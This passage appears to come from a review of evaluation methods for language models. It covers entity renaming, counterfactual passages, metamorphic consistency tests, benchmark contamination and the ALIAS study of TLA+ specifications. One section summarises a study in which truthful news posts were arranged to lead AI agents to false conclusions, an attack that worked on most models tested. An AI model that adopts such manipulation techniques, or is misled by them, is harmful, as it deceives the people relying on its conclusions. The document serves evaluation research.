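Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, used invented names to separate the two kinds of knowledge. They started with a real drug for each of about 650 standard endings and other name parts. They turned ampicillin, for example, into "dimicillin", which has a meaningless stem and a real ending, and "dimiglimto", which is meaningless throughout. They asked ten models a multiple-choice question about what the drug is, with "non-existent drug" as one option. In a second test, they asked whether the drug is effective for a particular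 condition.

In these tests from June 2026, the models accepted invented drugs more readily when the name had a real drug ending. On the multiple-choice question, larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 3 Flash, were more likely than models with seven billion parameters to pick the definition that fit the ending. On the second question, two small models with extra medical training, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, often treated even the meaningless words as medicines. Some models also accepted "tablecillin". Asking for reasoning before the answer made the models less likely to accept invented drugs, but also slightly less likely to accept real ones.

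A pharmacist who saw the name "dimicillin" would probably also guess that it is an antibiotic, so the multiple-choice answers are not very alarming. Telling a patient that the drug works is much worse. Mo and colleagues examined 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real and found that 79% contained claims they could trace to real drugs.

Three scores show how much a model relies on each part of a real drug's name. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the right definition or to "yes". The score for the ending is

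[p(dimicillin) − p(dimiglimto)] / [p(ampicillin) − p(dimiglimto)]

The score for the stem uses the same formula, with "ampiglimto" replacing "dimicillin" in the numerator. The score for the whole name is 1 minus the other two scores. Suppose p is 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for dimicillin, 0.2 for ampiglimto and 0.1 for dimiglimto. The ending then scores 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the stem and the whole name score 0.125 each.

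Mo and colleagues averaged these scores over ten sets of invented names per drug, and sorted 653 drugs by the highest score:

| Model | Question | Ending | Whole name | Stem or mixed | No clear signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 34 | 384 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Effectiveness | 80 | 172 | 67 | 334 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 40 | 250 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Effectiveness | 110 | 187 | 98 | 258 |
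| Meditron3-7B | Multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 55 | 242 |
| Meditron3-7B | Effectiveness | 39 | 97 | 43 | 474 |

The ending of the antihistamine name antazoline scored 2.27 in Olmo 3. A score above 1 means invented names with this ending were more convincing to the model than the real name. The model also confused antazoline with naphazoline and described the wrong mechanism.

Ai2, the research institute that develops Olmo, summarised the study in *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026). The summary reports that 51% to 59% of the drugs, those in the last column for Olmo 3, produced little sign of drug-specific knowledge. A drug has no clear signal if the model's response to the real name is not reliably different from its response to meaningless words. This happens when the model doesn't know the drug, but also when it accepts everything, so the summary's reading is too simple.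 Meditron3-7B shows no clear signal for 474 drugs on the second question, although it leaned towards "yes" for 91% of them.

Ai2 also reports that models depend more on the ending of a drug's name when the drug is rare in the training data. For Olmo 3, Mo and colleagues found this on the multiple-choice question, where the rank correlation between a drug's frequency and the score for its ending was −0.21. The correlation was −0.06 and not significant on the question about effectiveness.

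A tester can't rely on the model's explanations to reveal this pattern. When Qwen2.5 7B had to explain its choice of definition for each of 70 invented drug names with real endings, it picked the definition that fits the ending 41 times but mentioned the ending in only eight of those 41 explanations.

### Chinese medicines that sound like their ingredients

The names of traditional Chinese medicines are a less reliable guide to their ingredients. New Snow Tablets, for example, contain no snow. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked eight models for the ingredients of 220 medicines in the official Chinese pharmacopoeia. The models were all small or already old at the time, and included GPT-3.5 Turbo and several models with seven billion parameters.

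The models were wrong about most of the medicines. One version of BianCang, a model specialised in Chinese medicine, listed saiga horn as the only ingredient of Saiga Horn Capsules, which have ten. It also included licorice in 153 of its 220 answers, although only 55 of the medicines contain it. In a second test, the models judged whether lists of ingredients were correct. Half of the lists were wrong, but four models answered "yes" every time. Supplying relevant pages of the pharmacopoeia raised the accuracy of one of these, a Chinese version of Llama 3 8B, from 50% to 82%, but the model still accepted about a third of the wrong lists.

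Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on names. Their examples make this plausible, but they did not compare answers to questions that differ only in the name. A preference for common herbs explains many of the errors equally well. A direct test would be to ask the models about the same medicine under its usual name and under an alias that doesn't mention an ingredient. This test would still not flag the four models that always answered "yes" in the second test.

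### Correcting tables of renamed entities

Renaming an entity should not change a model's answer if the input contains all the necessary information. The most recent evidence comes from data cleaning, where a model receives a table with errors and must correct them. In *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2027, published in November 2026 ahead of its journal volume), Yang, Zhang and colleagues renamed the hospitals, films and breweries in three standard test tables. One version used invented names built from English words, and another used meaningless syllables. The errors stayed in the same cells.

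The paper highlights a result about films. In 190 rows, the year column contained three consecutive years, such as "2007 2008 2009", and the model had to replace them with the right one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose correctly for 91% of the real films, but only 18% of films with word names and 13% of those with syllable names. Accuracy dropped similarly for the three other commercial models, GPT-6.1-Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3.

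The year column was the same in all versions, but it doesn't determine the answer. Always choosing the middle year would have been correct in 167 of the 190 rows, though the instructions did not mention this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was correct in 173 rows for real films, so it must have known when at least some of them came out. For invented films, it mostly picked the first year. The drop in its score shows that the original score depended on familiar films, but choosing the wrong year for an invented film is a minor fault.

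The hospital table has a similar problem. Its errors are mostly characters replaced by "x". The table below shows the F1 for repairs to names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifying details.

| Model | Original table | Word names | Syllable names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

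Much of this loss was unavoidable. In the version with syllable names, 97 of the 219 errors were in numbers, and nobody can restore a missing digit in a random phone number. But the researchers had built the names from only 24 syllables, so 95 of the damaged names had a single possible repair. The models were not given the syllables and had to infer them from the rest of the table. GPT-6.1-Sol restored 74 of these names, while the other three commercial models restored between 8 and 12.

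The brewery table gives the fairest test because every error contains the information needed to correct it. In 127 rows, for example, the state had run into the city column, as in "San Francisco CA". GPT-6.1-Sol corrected all 127 cities in the original table and in both renamed versions, and GLM-5.3 corrected between 116 and 120 in each. Of the eight models, four of them older open ones, only Qwen3.8-Max had a statistically significant drop, from 122 with real names to 82 with syllable names. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total barely changed, from 20 in the original table to 22 with syllable names, but it missed most of the errors in both.

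### When the text contradicts what the model knows

Yang and colleagues also tested whether models would leave a value unchanged when it contradicted a familiar fact. In one row, they gave Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken*, a 2008 film by Pierre Morel. The matching row was identical except that the film had an invented title. They counted how often a model replaced the given director with the real one. The table includes only films whose real director the model could name when asked.

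| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to trust the table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 53 of 57 | 0 of 57 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 of 57 | 10 of 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 of 57 | 12 of 57 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 of 57 | 23 of 57 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 37 of 53 | 32 of 53 |

No model wrote in the real director when the title was invented, so the familiar title must have caused these changes. Under the ordinary instructions, the changes are hard to criticise, because the task was to correct errors and Kubrick did not direct *Taken*. The second column is a proper test of invariance, because its instructions state that the table takes priority over outside knowledge. GPT-6.1-Sol passed completely, but Qwen3.8-Max still departed from the table for 40% of the films. A tester who left out that instruction would have concluded that GPT-6.1-Sol is among the models most easily misled by a familiar name.

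Familiar facts influenced the models more in some cases than in others. When the researchers assigned hospitals and breweries to the wrong city, models given the ordinary instructions restored the correct city in at most 4% of hospital cases and at most 14% of brewery cases.

Longpre and colleagues (2021) altered passages to create the same kind of conflict in reading comprehension. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) published 99,094 such passages as training and test material, without results for any model. Their program finds the name that answers the question and replaces it throughout the passage with one from a bank of 76,953 names. In one altered passage, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes to Kiyomori instead of to Saint Bernadette.

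The expected relation is equivariance. In another passage, "Amritsar" replaces "Chicago", and a model that answers "Chicago" both times has probably used its memory.

A tester should inspect the passages before relying on them, though. Ju and colleagues match entities only by broad type, such as person or place, and in the Chicago example their program produced "Amritsar, Illinois" and the "Amritsar White Sox". A model may have trouble with a town called Amritsar in Illinois even if it is using the text. In another example, the expected answer to a question about the rufiyaa is "Sri Lanka", but the altered passage still describes it as the currency of the Maldives. If the paper prints that passage correctly, a model that follows it will fail the test.

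The program can also go wrong when the answer is part of a longer name. If the answer is "Lyon" and the passage mentions only the University of Lyon, the program may replace the university's full name with that of another organisation and expect the new name as the answer to a question about a city. The researchers ran automatic checks on 200 passages and report that all passed. Those checks confirm that the new name is present and the old one is gone, but not that the question still makes sense.

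### Names in news stories

Names may matter less when a model has to draw a conclusion from a longer story. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) studied such conclusions using rumours from six real news events. They arranged truthful posts to make a reader infer something the posts do not establish. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death, and the models concluded that he was the first victim. Twelve of the 14 models, from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families, accepted more than 65% of such claims.

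The models' responses might have drawn on information about the events and rumours in their training data. To check how much the names contributed, Hu and colleagues replaced them in otherwise unchanged posts, and separately had a model rewrite the stories. Rewriting the stories changed the responses more than replacing the names did, which suggests that the selection and wording of the posts affected the responses more than prior information about the people involved. However, a rewritten story differs from the original in far more than its names, so the comparison is uneven, and a smaller effect of names can still be real.

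## How does consistency testing compare with a labelled benchmark?

A labelled benchmark measures how often a system is right on a fixed set of texts, while a consistency test measures how often its answers to related texts conflict, on as many texts as the tester can collect. Cho and colleagues drew their texts from labelled datasets, so they could check the same answers for both correctness and consistency.

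### How often the two tests agree

Cho and colleagues recorded whether each metamorphic group satisfied the relation and whether its source answer matched the label. The averages in the table add up to 101% because they are rounded.

| | Relation holds | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| Source answer right | 53% | 11% |
| Source answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

The test caught about 27% of the wrong source answers, since 10 of every 37 groups with one violated the relation. It missed the rest, in most cases presumably because the model repeated its mistake on the follow-up input. The share caught was lowest for GPT-4, the most accurate of the three models, at 19%, compared with 22% for Llama 3.1 and 28% for Hermes 2. These figures are for one relation at a time. Each text went through many relations, and one relation may catch a wrong answer that another misses, so all of them together probably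 caught more.

The results for separate tasks are less encouraging:

| Task | Wrong source answers | Violations when the source answer was wrong | Violations when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| Natural language inference | 29% | 21% | 18% |
| Sentiment analysis | 18% | 28% | 27% |
| Relation extraction | 87% | 34% | 31% |

Within each task, violations were almost as common when the source answer (the answer to the original text) was right as when it was wrong. If errors were independent, a two-label system with a 20% error rate would violate an invariance relation in 80% of groups with a wrong source answer and 20% of groups with a right one. Consistent errors lower the first rate, and false alarms raise the second. In sentiment analysis, the models also gave numerical scores, so a model could violate a relation without changing its verdict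 from positive to negative. A tester who sees a violation therefore shouldn't assume that the source answer is the wrong one.

The 87% for relation extraction reflects the labels more than the models. The dataset lists several relations for each text, but the researchers picked one at random as the right answer, so a model could give another correct relation and be marked wrong. When this task is excluded, the metamorphic relations caught about a fifth of the models' wrong answers to the original inputs.

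### Errors that only the relation found

In 11% of groups, the relation failed although the source answer was right. Cho and colleagues present these as faults that labelled testing misses. If the violation is genuine and the source label is correct, the follow-up answer must be wrong. But the follow-up answers had no labels, so nobody could confirm that every one was wrong, and 38% of the violations the researchers inspected were false alarms.

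If false alarms were spread evenly over all violations, about 7% of groups would contain a newly found error. The true figure could be lower, because a false alarm contains no wrong answer. If the labels are correct, every false alarm is therefore in a group with a right source answer. False alarms make up 38% of all violations, or 8% of groups, so only about 3% of groups would then contain a new error. Both figures are rough, because the inspected sample weighted rare and common violations equally.

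The comparison also favours the metamorphic relation in one respect, because it could reveal an error in either of two texts per group, while the labelled test covered only one. A tester who also labelled the follow-up inputs would have found the same errors, plus those the system made consistently across both texts.

### What each test costs

An annotator has to read every text in a benchmark, but the labels can then be used to score any number of models with no further human work. Adding texts to a consistency test takes almost no work, but somebody has to read the new violations that each model produces. Cho and colleagues' tests produced about 99,000 violations, which would take about 1,650 hours to read at one minute each. Their statement that metamorphic testing finds faults "at zero human cost" is therefore true only if the time spent reading the reports is not counted.

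Terragni writes that defining a relation almost certainly takes less work than labelling even a fraction of the texts it can test. That is right about producing the tests, but it leaves out the work of reading the reports they generate. A team that reads 1,000 reports has to compare two texts and two answers each time, which is probably more work than labelling 1,000 short texts.

Labels also make it possible to estimate a system's accuracy. If a system is right on 940 of 1,000 randomly chosen texts, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 92.5% to 95.5%. Metamorphic groups can't provide such an estimate, however many are tested, without an assumption about how often errors coincide.

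### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark score applies only to texts like those in the benchmark. CoNLL03 contains the names that appeared in its news stories, so a recogniser can score 98% on people's names there and still miss a sixth of Vietnamese ones. Adding more texts from the same source would not reveal these misses.

Labels can also be wrong. More than a tenth of the test sentences in TACRED had a wrongly marked entity, and the labels that Cho and colleagues used for relation extraction were incomplete. If 5% of labels are wrong, a perfect system scores 95%, and a difference of two points between good systems may only reflect which one repeats more of the annotators' mistakes.

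Public test questions may also end up in a model's training data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results together with the correct answer, which was true of 13.8% of the questions. A page on the web isn't necessarily in a model's training data, and the search may have missed pages that are. Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate that leaked questions add about 4 percentage points to accuracy, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a constant of 0.4, not by measuring a difference in scores.

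A labelled benchmark may not test the task a model will be used for. Terragni points out that standard benchmarks rarely match the setting where a company uses a model, and that new applications appear faster than anyone can build benchmarks for them. For example, a hotel chain that wants to sort complaints in four languages will learn little from a model's score on English film reviews, but it can run a consistency test on its own complaints the same day.

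### A benchmark with new names

A tester who has a suitable benchmark can combine the two methods by substituting names in its texts and scoring the system again on the new texts, with labels carried over from the originals. Most of the tests of task-specific models work this way.

Labels carried over from the original inputs reveal cases where the model gives the same wrong answer before and after substitution, which a metamorphic relation alone misses. They also show which of two conflicting answers is wrong. With them, a tester can count separately the answers that became wrong and those that became right, which partly cancel out in the overall accuracy. A tester should therefore report how many answers changed in each direction, along with the two scores.

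The labels are only as reliable as the substitution, so this method needs the same checks as any other name replacement. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a study of whether models recognise insincere politeness, is an example of careful checking. The researchers replaced characters' names, aliases and titles containing names in 525 multiple-choice questions, using two sets of pseudonyms. A program checked that it could reverse every replacement. Two LLMs that were not given the correct answers then looked for changes in meaning, and the researchers dropped 17 questions that they could not fix or that depended on a name.

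On the remaining 508 questions, four of the five models were 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points less accurate with pseudonyms, and Qwen3.8-Max lost the most. The fifth, CPR, kept its overall accuracy. The dialogue and plot were the same in every version, so the four models' answers must have depended partly on the names. The drop does not show whether these models remembered the characters or found the new names harder to follow.

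Such tests can also change numbers and dates, and which change matters more depends on the model. *MemoReason* (2026) compares the effects of changing names and changing numbers on 400 questions about documents, chosen so that the right answer stays the same. Olmo 3 7B Instruct scored 58.3% on the original documents, 57.7% when only numbers and dates changed, and 54.5% when only names changed. Only the loss from new names was statistically significant. Neither loss was significant for the version of the model that reasons before answering. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did better with new names (84.8%) than with new numbers and dates (82.1%).

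### Names and numbers in GSM-Symbolic

In the best-known study of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school-level arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K dataset into templates. Each template had blanks for numbers and names, including names of people, foods, places and currencies. They filled each template in 50 ways to produce 5,000 questions and calculated the new answers with a formula. They reviewed by hand ten versions of each template and any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

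Most of the 25 models tested scored lower on the new questions. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79.1% and Phi-3.5-mini from 88% to 82.1%, while GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. The researchers suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into training data. They also took the results as support for the much broader claim that the language models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

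When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, most of the drop disappeared, and the score on the original questions was close to the middle of the scores on the altered sets. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more, and changing both lowered it further. The study is therefore weak evidence that names affect accuracy in arithmetic, but it does show that they affect individual answers, because scores still varied between sets that differed only in names. The researchers call this variation striking and say they would not expect it from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics.

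*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) disputes the larger claim on statistical grounds, pointing out that a score on 100 questions is uncertain by several points. After allowing for this uncertainty, it finds that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better. Seven unrelated models, analysed together, showed some evidence of a general decline.

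The critics also found that the new numbers were often larger. In a template about toys, the original total was 62, but the new totals ranged from 100 to 500. The critics measured how often two models correctly add numbers of different lengths and estimated the effect on this template. With the larger numbers, the probability that Phi-3.5-mini gets all three calculations right would fall from 86.6% to 82.1%. This drop of 4.5 points is close to the 5.9 points that the model lost on the whole benchmark. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated drop was only 0.8 points.

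In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. They reject those assumptions, arguing that a system that understands a question should get every version right, instead of succeeding with some fixed probability. That may describe an ideal reasoner, but a score based on 100 questions is still uncertain.

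Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with a better analysis that accounts for the shared difficulty of all versions of a template. Eight models showed a significant change. In four, the change was no longer significant after the researchers allowed for the size of the numbers. In five of the eight, it disappeared in every other prompt format they tried. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach significance, so the other 12 models may have been affected too. All 20 were small, older models, and neither reanalysis separated names from numbers.

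Much of the publicity concerned another test, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to each question, such as that five of the kiwis picked were smaller than average. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with newly written remarks and had GPT-5.5 judge whether each was irrelevant. It approved only 117 of 945. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 2 points, which could be chance. The researchers had kept the old answer for questions where a reasonable reader might give a new one. A careless change of name can also make the old answer unreliable.

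### Renaming as a test for memorised answers

If a model has memorised a benchmark, changing the names should make its memory less useful, so many researchers have treated a lower score after renaming as a sign that the test leaked. *Hubble* (2025) provides some direct support for this. Researchers put known test questions into the training data of their own models, and the models did not do better on near-copies of those questions, so what they had memorised was tied to the exact text.

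A lower score after entity substitution doesn't prove memorisation, because scores can fall for other reasons. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions so that a description replaced the name of the main person or thing. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, which they read as a sign of memorisation. But the new questions were also harder, because the models had to work out what each description referred to. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 29% on the original questions, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in the way the researchers collected its answers.

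In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested seven LLMs on two well-known collections of software bugs. They altered the code without changing what it does, then compared how often the models repaired the original and altered versions. They also measured how predictable the original code was to each model, since a model tends to assign a high probability to text it has memorised. They conclude that the two measurements together are better evidence that the bugs leaked into the training data than either alone.

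### What ALIAS found

*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful examination of renaming so far. It studies a benchmark in which an LLM reads an English description of a system and has to write a formal specification of it in TLA+. Engineers use TLA+ to describe how a system such as a database may behave, and a program called a model checker then searches the description for design errors.

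TLA+ suits this purpose because the model checker can also test the renamed tasks. Bisharat and colleagues replaced every author-chosen name in a specification, such as those of variables and rules, with a random string of the same length. They kept only the 111 tasks whose renamed specification still passed the model checker. In most of the studies of ordinary text, people or language models had to judge whether a replacement was valid.

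Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 wrote five specifications for each version of each task. Under the benchmark's usual grading, Opus 4.8 was right in 28.3% of cases with the original names and 18.2% with random ones, while GPT-5 was right in 9.2% and 7.0%. A researcher who relied on renaming alone would conclude that about a third of Opus 4.8's score came from memory.

Most of the drop came from the grading. The benchmark gives the model checker a list of rules to check, and a specification fails if it doesn't use the exact names on the list. In 78 of the 111 tasks, the English description leaves out at least one of these names. For example, one task's list includes a rule called "TypeOK", which the description never mentions. A model could guess that name because many TLA+ authors use it, but no model could guess "Octvcq", the rule's name after renaming.

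In the 78 tasks with a missing name, Opus 4.8's score fell from 11.3% to zero. In the other 33, it fell from 68.5% to 61.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same answers by behaviour. Their program matches the variables in the model's specification with those in the correct one, whatever their names. The model checker then tests whether the two specifications allow the same behaviours. The program accepted all 90 renamed versions of the correct specifications that it could handle, and rejected all 105 versions that the researchers had deliberately broken.

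| Model and grading, on the same 90 tasks | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, by name | 31.8% | 21.3% |
| Opus 4.8, by behaviour | 38.4% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5, by behaviour | 10.9% | 10.9% |

The drop for Opus 4.8 shrank from about 10 points to 3.1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 7.3, so it may be zero or several points. The behaviour test rejects some correct specifications that are written in an unusual way. Even if every answer that passed only the old grading also counted as correct, the drop would be 5.1 points, about half the original figure.

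### Separating memory from unfamiliar names

Even with fair grading, a lower score on tasks with random names has two possible causes. The model may have remembered the original tasks, or it may find random names harder to work with. To separate these causes, Bisharat and colleagues split the tasks into two halves and trained one copy of Gemma 4 31B on each half, so that every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. They did the same with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

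If c is the share of correct answers with the original names and r the share with the new names, the part of the drop that is due to this training is

(c − r) on familiar tasks − (c − r) on new tasks

Renaming lowered Gemma's accuracy from 22.0% to 17.1% on familiar tasks (4.9 points) and from 14.0% to 12.7% on new ones (1.3 points). The 3.6-point difference between these drops is the estimated effect of memory. For Qwen, renaming lowered accuracy on new tasks by 4.9 points, and the estimated effect of memory was 3.3 points. The confidence intervals for both memory estimates include zero.

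Memory showed up more clearly in the probability the models assigned to the correct specification. Training on a task raised the average log-probability per token by 0.34 for Qwen, and renaming cut that gain to 0.18. The gain also shrank in the parts of the text that renaming had not changed.

Bisharat and colleagues conclude that a drop after renaming can have three causes: memorised answers, grading that requires names the model never received, and the difficulty of unfamiliar names. Their estimate for the third may be too high. The tasks come from public code collections, so both models could have seen the "new" ones in their original training, and renaming would then have disrupted that memory too. The researchers also trained the models on each specification together with its English description, whereas specifications on the web usually appear alone. When they trained the models on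 specifications alone, they found no clear effect on the number of correct answers.

A common test for memorisation also failed here. Given the first 40% of a published file, Opus 4.8 reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of the rest in 46 of the 111 cases. But because TLA+ files share a lot of standard text, it also did so for 25 of the renamed files, which it could never have seen. Renaming did not lower performance more on tasks with a long match than on the others.

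All three causes can affect ordinary text. In question answering, a benchmark may accept "New York City", "New York" and "NYC" as answers, but only "Ulaanbaatar" after the substitution. A model that answers "Ulan Bator" is then marked wrong even though its answer is correct. A tester can avoid this by collecting aliases for the new names too. To check for memorisation, the tester can make the same substitutions in questions written after the model's training ended. If the score falls as much on those questions as on the benchmark, memorisation is probably not the reason.

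A benchmark with renamed entities can be useful even if a drop in score doesn't prove that the original leaked into the training data. The model is less able to repeat memorised answers, so its score may be closer to what it can do on new texts.

### Dividing the work

Consistency tests are most useful on texts that nobody has labelled, such as the messages a product receives every day. To check each new version of a product, Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations designed for that product. Suppose a team keeps 10,000 pairs of customer messages, and the failure rate rises from 4.0% to 4.8% after an update. A rise that large would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

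A fall in the failure rate is harder to interpret, because the new version may be better or it may have started to give the same answer to everything. The team can check for the second case by tracking how often each answer occurs and by also scoring the new version on a few hundred labelled messages.

Cho and colleagues also suggest using violations to decide which texts people should label. This is a sensible way to find errors, because every genuine violation contains one. In their results, though, a violation revealed little about the source answer, so annotators should label both texts in the group. They should also label a random sample of the groups without a violation, because those groups contained most of the wrong source answers.

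Texts chosen in this way can't be averaged directly to get an error rate. If v is the failure rate, and e₁ and e₂ are the shares of wrong source answers in groups with and without a violation, the error rate on the source inputs is

e = v·e₁ + (1 − v)·e₂

Suppose 12% of groups contain a violation, and the team labels 300 source texts from groups with a violation and 300 from groups without one. It finds 90 wrong answers (30%) in the first set and 15 (5%) in the second. The error rate is then 0.12 × 0.30 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 8%. Dividing the 105 wrong answers by the 600 texts would overstate it as 17.5%.

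Any claim about accuracy needs labelled texts that resemble the ones the system will receive. A company that wants to tell a hospital that its program finds 98% of patients' names must have people mark the names in a random sample of that hospital's notes. It can then substitute names from the communities the hospital serves, carry over the labels, and also report the score for each community.
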